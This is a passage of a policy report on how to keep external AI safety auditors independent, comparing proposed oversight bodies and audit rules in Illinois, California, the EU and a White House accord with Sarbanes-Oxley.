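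Direct access to the board helps only if directors want to know about problems. Some may prefer to fix a problem quietly or may be too close to the chief executive to raise a challenge. They may also lack the expertise to tell a serious finding from a routine one. Protection would be stronger if independent directors appointed and dismissed the auditor, as audit committees do at American listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the unredacted report to the board and, in some cases, to a regulator. If the regulator received it at the same time, the board would find it much harder to ignore.

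An auditor also needs protection after publication. Technology companies have used legal threats against outside researchers. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising system. Those researchers had no audit agreement with Facebook, whereas an invited AI auditor signs confidentiality terms, which give the developer further grounds to sue.

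Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel through which auditors could report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour that would protect auditors from liability only if they act in good faith and follow established best practices. A careless auditor who leaked a developer's secrets could still be sued.

All these measures reduce what an auditor loses by being frank, but retaliation is often hard to prove. A developer that drops its auditor after a harsh report can say that it wanted different expertise, which may be true. Anti-retaliation rules therefore work best where the developer cannot drop the auditor, either because the term is guaranteed or because somebody else makes the appointment. No rule can do much to protect an individual evaluator from losing a job offer she might otherwise have received.

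### A public body to inspect the auditors

Raji and colleagues proposed an audit oversight board for AI in 2022. The board could be part of a public agency or a separate public-interest institution. It would set standards for audits, monitor and discipline auditors, and decide whether to require rotation or ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Raji and colleagues also wanted a register of audit results, available at least in summary, so that a company could not use a confidentiality agreement to hide an unfavourable result.

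Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to inspect the firms that audit American public companies. They cite research that found that firms the PCAOB could inspect did better audits than firms it could not, which were mostly foreign. Differences between countries may explain some of that gap. Another study found that PCAOB inspections improved audit quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

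In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues made a similar proposal in a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. They chose a nonprofit because they think it could adapt as quickly as the private sector. They also want standard contract terms, so that developers cannot shop around for an auditor who accepts weak terms.

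The power to revoke accreditation would help with the problem that AI auditors have few potential clients. An auditor that lost its accreditation would lose every developer as a client at once, including any that like lenient auditors.

Brundage and colleagues note that PCAOB inspections have repeatedly found auditors who paid too little attention to detail or treated the audit as a box-ticking exercise. These problems have persisted through more than two decades of inspection. An AI overseer's own checks could also become box-ticking, because it is much easier to check that an auditor kept records and declared its conflicts than to check whether the auditor was right to call a safeguard adequate. Raji and colleagues warn that very detailed standards can encourage box-ticking by making auditors rely less on their own judgement.

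The AVERI paper favors accreditation over government licensing, partly because licensing can reduce the supply of auditors without improving their work. Several studies of American accountants found that tightening or loosening licensing rules made no meaningful difference to quality. But accreditation can also keep newcomers out, particularly if established auditors write criteria that they already meet. The paper's 48 authors included staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce. Their experience is useful, but the proposed body would inspect their employers.

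An overseer would also have to recruit from the same small pool as the auditors and developers, so its inspectors could have the same friendships and career hopes as the people they inspect. If it also ran the pooled fund, drew the auditors and organised the backchecks, a government that wanted lenient audits would need to influence only one institution. Dividing these jobs among several bodies would make such influence harder but would add bureaucracy.

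The overseer would have to decide when to publish its findings. The PCAOB keeps some criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months, which gives the firm a strong reason to improve. AI developers can release several models in that time. If an AI overseer copied the rule, people could spend months relying on safety reports from an auditor whose methods the overseer already knew were weak.

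## What laws and voluntary accords require of AI auditors

No government appears to have created a public inspectorate for AI auditors. By December 2026, Illinois had passed a law requiring the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, and California had passed rules for auditors but did not require any developer to hire one. The European Union relies mainly on a code that developers sign voluntarily, although the European Commission can also send in experts it chooses.

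| Regime | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who receives the report | Who can punish the auditor for a false report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer, then the state and the public with redactions | Nobody, under the act itself | January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Usually the audited company | Usually the audited company | The audited company | The state, by removing the auditor from a registry | January 2029 |
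| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer, at market rates | No rule | The state, by ending the auditor's official status | State criteria due by January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | No rule | The developer and the EU's AI Office | Nobody, under the Code itself | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, by ending the appointment | August 2026 |
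| White House accord | The developer, in practice | The developer or donors, in practice | Unclear | Nobody | September 2026 |

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law's audit requirement applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

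The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on that framework, which is a narrower task than finding out whether a model is safe. The framework must cover ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the company's internal use of its own models. But the developer sets its own thresholds, so a company with lax thresholds could follow them and get a clean report.

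An auditor checking compliance with the same section of the act could arguably examine a company's public claims too, because the section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption would probably protect wording like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", which was accurate but more reassuring than the company's private analysis.

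The Illinois act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, and from making the fee depend on the result. It does not define "financial interest". Anthropic presumably could not hire Goodfire while it owned part of Goodfire, but OpenAI could. Accenture is harder to classify because it earns money by bringing Claude to other businesses. That is a financial interest in the everyday sense, but a court might decide that the phrase covers only ownership. No audit has taken place under the act yet, so nobody knows how Illinois will interpret it.

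The ban also does not clearly cover individual evaluators who own shares in the developer or are discussing a job with it. For them the act relies on disclosure. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, any conflicts they had and how the auditor manages conflicts, and the lead auditor must sign it. These requirements make it harder for a team to distance itself from a bad audit by changing firms, as some of Arthur Andersen's teams may have done when they took their clients elsewhere.

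The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Some of these restrictions are sensible security, but without notes it would be hard for the auditor to defend a disputed finding or for a second team to check the auditor's findings.

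The act does not mention interviews. Its whistleblower section protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not if they report it only to an external auditor. An employee who told an auditor about a hidden problem would be protected only if some other law applied. This gap matters because OpenAI dismissed three researchers, at least two of whom blamed their contact with evaluators.

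The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The act gives the auditor no right to comment on the redactions, though METR and Apollo have both obtained that right by contract. The state may request the report, but that copy can be redacted too. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain some, but the act doesn't explain how.

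Only the attorney general can sue under the act. A developer that skips the audit, misleads the public or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.006% of a year's revenue. The fine alone would give such a company little reason to pressure its auditor, though bad publicity might give it much more. An auditor who writes a false report faces no penalty under the act, but other laws, such as those on fraud, may apply.

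### California

California completed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026), requires the state to open a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

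AB 1405 has the most detailed conflict rules of any AI audit law described here. An auditor may not take the job if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, and the audit team may not include anyone who worked for the audited company in the past 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. No one may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

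If METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been a covered audit, these rules would have required METR to remove its evaluator once the job talks began. Petra, the hypothetical evaluator who left a developer 14 months ago, could take part despite her old job. She could not pursue the new offer until she had finished, and the general test would apply to her husband's shares.

An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and in 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted amendments to "further restrict the revolving door between auditors and auditees". Legislators later removed the 12-month ban. An evaluator can now start negotiating for a job with the company the day after her part in the audit ends, so the hope of an offer can still influence what she writes.

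The report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. It must list what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, which would help anyone checking the work later.

California can punish the auditor directly. Anyone can report misconduct to the state, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The law also protects the auditor's employees if they report violations. An auditor removed from the registry would lose all its covered work in the state at once, so in DeAngelo's terms the threat of removal makes the bond larger. But the state acts on complaints and has no duty to inspect auditors routinely, and outsiders who cannot read a report are unlikely to complain about it. Licensed accountants can follow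 their profession's independence rules instead, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them.

SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state must publish criteria for this status by January 2028. The organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but their fees may not depend on the result. Each year they must report to the state and the legislature any funding changes that bear on their independence. These reports could reveal some of the donor ties that are hard to trace today, though the law lets the organisations decide which changes are relevant.

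*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary, so no developer has to use an auditor. A developer might still want an audit for use in court, because the law makes an audit done to a recognised standard relevant but not conclusive evidence when someone sues over harm from an AI system.

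Illinois therefore requires audits but has no registry of auditors. California will have a registry, though it won't require audits. AB 1405 appears to cover audits of compliance with California's laws, so an auditor working only under the Illinois act may never be subject to California's conflict rules, even if its office is in California.

### New York, Washington and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, probably does not require independent audits. Three law firms that advise clients on these statutes support this reading. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) states that neither New York nor California requires independent audits, Skadden describes the Illinois requirement as unique, and DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only one in any American AI law. However, WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation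 bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that the RAISE Act requires a single independent audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply.

Congress has not passed an equivalent. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations. Large developers would still choose and hire their auditors from the licensed organisations. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea. If a federal audit law passes, Illinois will let developers follow it instead of the state's rules, but only if its audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent.

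The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. All five frontier developers signed it, but it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. OpenAI counts the four assessors it chose itself towards its promise under the accord, so it evidently thinks the accord lets it choose its own assessors.

The board committee could be the most useful part of the accord if it hired the auditor and read the full report. It is unclear whether the accord requires signatories to give the committee either role. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already read its assessors' full reports, but having that access is different from appointing the assessors.

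### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds this requirement. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

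Signatories promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 working days. The field has a few dozen organisations, so a developer could quite often find no one suitable. It would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk was acceptable.

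The Code requires evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. California's SB 813 uses almost the same wording but omits "financial" and deals with payment separately. Even under the Code, an ordinary fee may not amount to dependence. That would depend on how much of the evaluator's income came from that developer.

After release, signatories also have to give outside evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators who publish findings and follow certain rules on responsible disclosure. Illinois has nothing comparable for auditors.

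The developer sends the AI Office a report on each model. The report must include any available reports from external evaluators or explain why none took part. The public may get only a summary. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. Neither the Code nor the act sets a penalty for an external evaluator who writes a false report.

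Article 92 of the act is the only provision in these regimes that takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including source code, and fine a developer that refuses. The experts must be independent of every AI provider, including the developer's competitors.

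This power is for particular cases rather than yearly audits, and the Commission does not appear to have announced any such appointment so far. Appointees who are independent of every provider could also be hard to find. METR already advises the AI Office, but it receives free tokens from developers, and an objector could argue that this compromises its independence.

### How the AI rules compare with Sarbanes-Oxley

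Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company still pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, sets its fee and receives its reports. The managers whose accounts are under review therefore do not control the engagement. The act also bans the auditor from selling the company consulting services such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. The partner in charge of the audit must hand over to another partner after five years.

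The act also made it illegal for a company's officers to coerce or mislead the auditor. The PCAOB, the public body that oversees audit firms, inspects the biggest ones every year and the others at least every three years. It can fine auditors or bar them from auditing.

| Sarbanes-Oxley rule | Illinois | California | EU | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company must have an audit | Yes, yearly | No | Signatories of the Code, with exceptions | Promised |
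| Independent directors hire the auditor | No | No | No, but the Commission can appoint experts | Unclear |
| Auditor may not sell most consulting | Only if it counts as a financial interest | Partly: no self-review or compromising business ties | Only if it creates dependence | Unclear |
| Lead auditor rotates | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Company may not pressure the auditor | No direct rule | No direct rule | Code bars retaliation over published findings | Unclear |
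| Public body inspects auditors | No | Investigates complaints only | No | No |

Illinois, California and the EU have no rule on auditor rotation, which may matter little while so few people can do the work. The lack of an audit committee requirement is harder to justify. Illinois could have required independent directors to choose the auditor. This would have cost almost nothing, since large companies already have boards, and it would not have increased the number of auditors needed.

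An inspectorate would cost more, and it would need standards to inspect against. Illinois tells its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from accounting, but AI has few standards like the detailed ones accountants use to judge a company's books. California's criteria for verification organisations are due on the day the Illinois audits begin, so the first auditors in Illinois may have to work without them.

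### Developers' support for the laws

WTOP News reported that Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and sent representatives to the signing. OpenAI endorsed it as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). On the day the House passed the bill, OpenAI also released a governance framework designed to fit the laws of Illinois, California and New York.

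Critics see this as companies shaping their own oversight. The Illinois act lets companies choose the auditor, pay it, write the framework it checks them against and redact its report, so they gave up little by supporting the act. In California, the working groups that advise on standards under SB 813 must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Those engineers know how the systems work, but they will also help write the tests that their employers may later have to pass.

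Supporters think a law needs rules companies can follow, and that an audit duty developers accept is better than a stricter one that never passes. They can also point out that the industry did not get everything it wanted. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to the Illinois audit clause because private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", but the clause passed anyway. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature because auditing lacked objective standards, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, but the bill also became law. The lack of standards is a real problem, but an industry can prolong it by opposing every law that would create demand for standards.

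The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes government licensing of auditors, as the source of the bill. An early version would have given developers a full defence against injury claims over a certified model. Legislators weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and then dropped it. Without that protection, certification by a lenient auditor is much less useful to developers, so the final law gives them less reason to look for one. But legislators also dropped a proposed state commission that, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it, would have written standards for audits and procedures for suspending auditors. An existing state agency now has a narrower version of that job.

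Support for a bill is therefore weak evidence of what a developer wants from its auditors. The developer's position on who should choose and pay them is better evidence. Anthropic has written that funding for embedded evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but the Illinois act it supported leaves each developer to hire and pay its own auditor.
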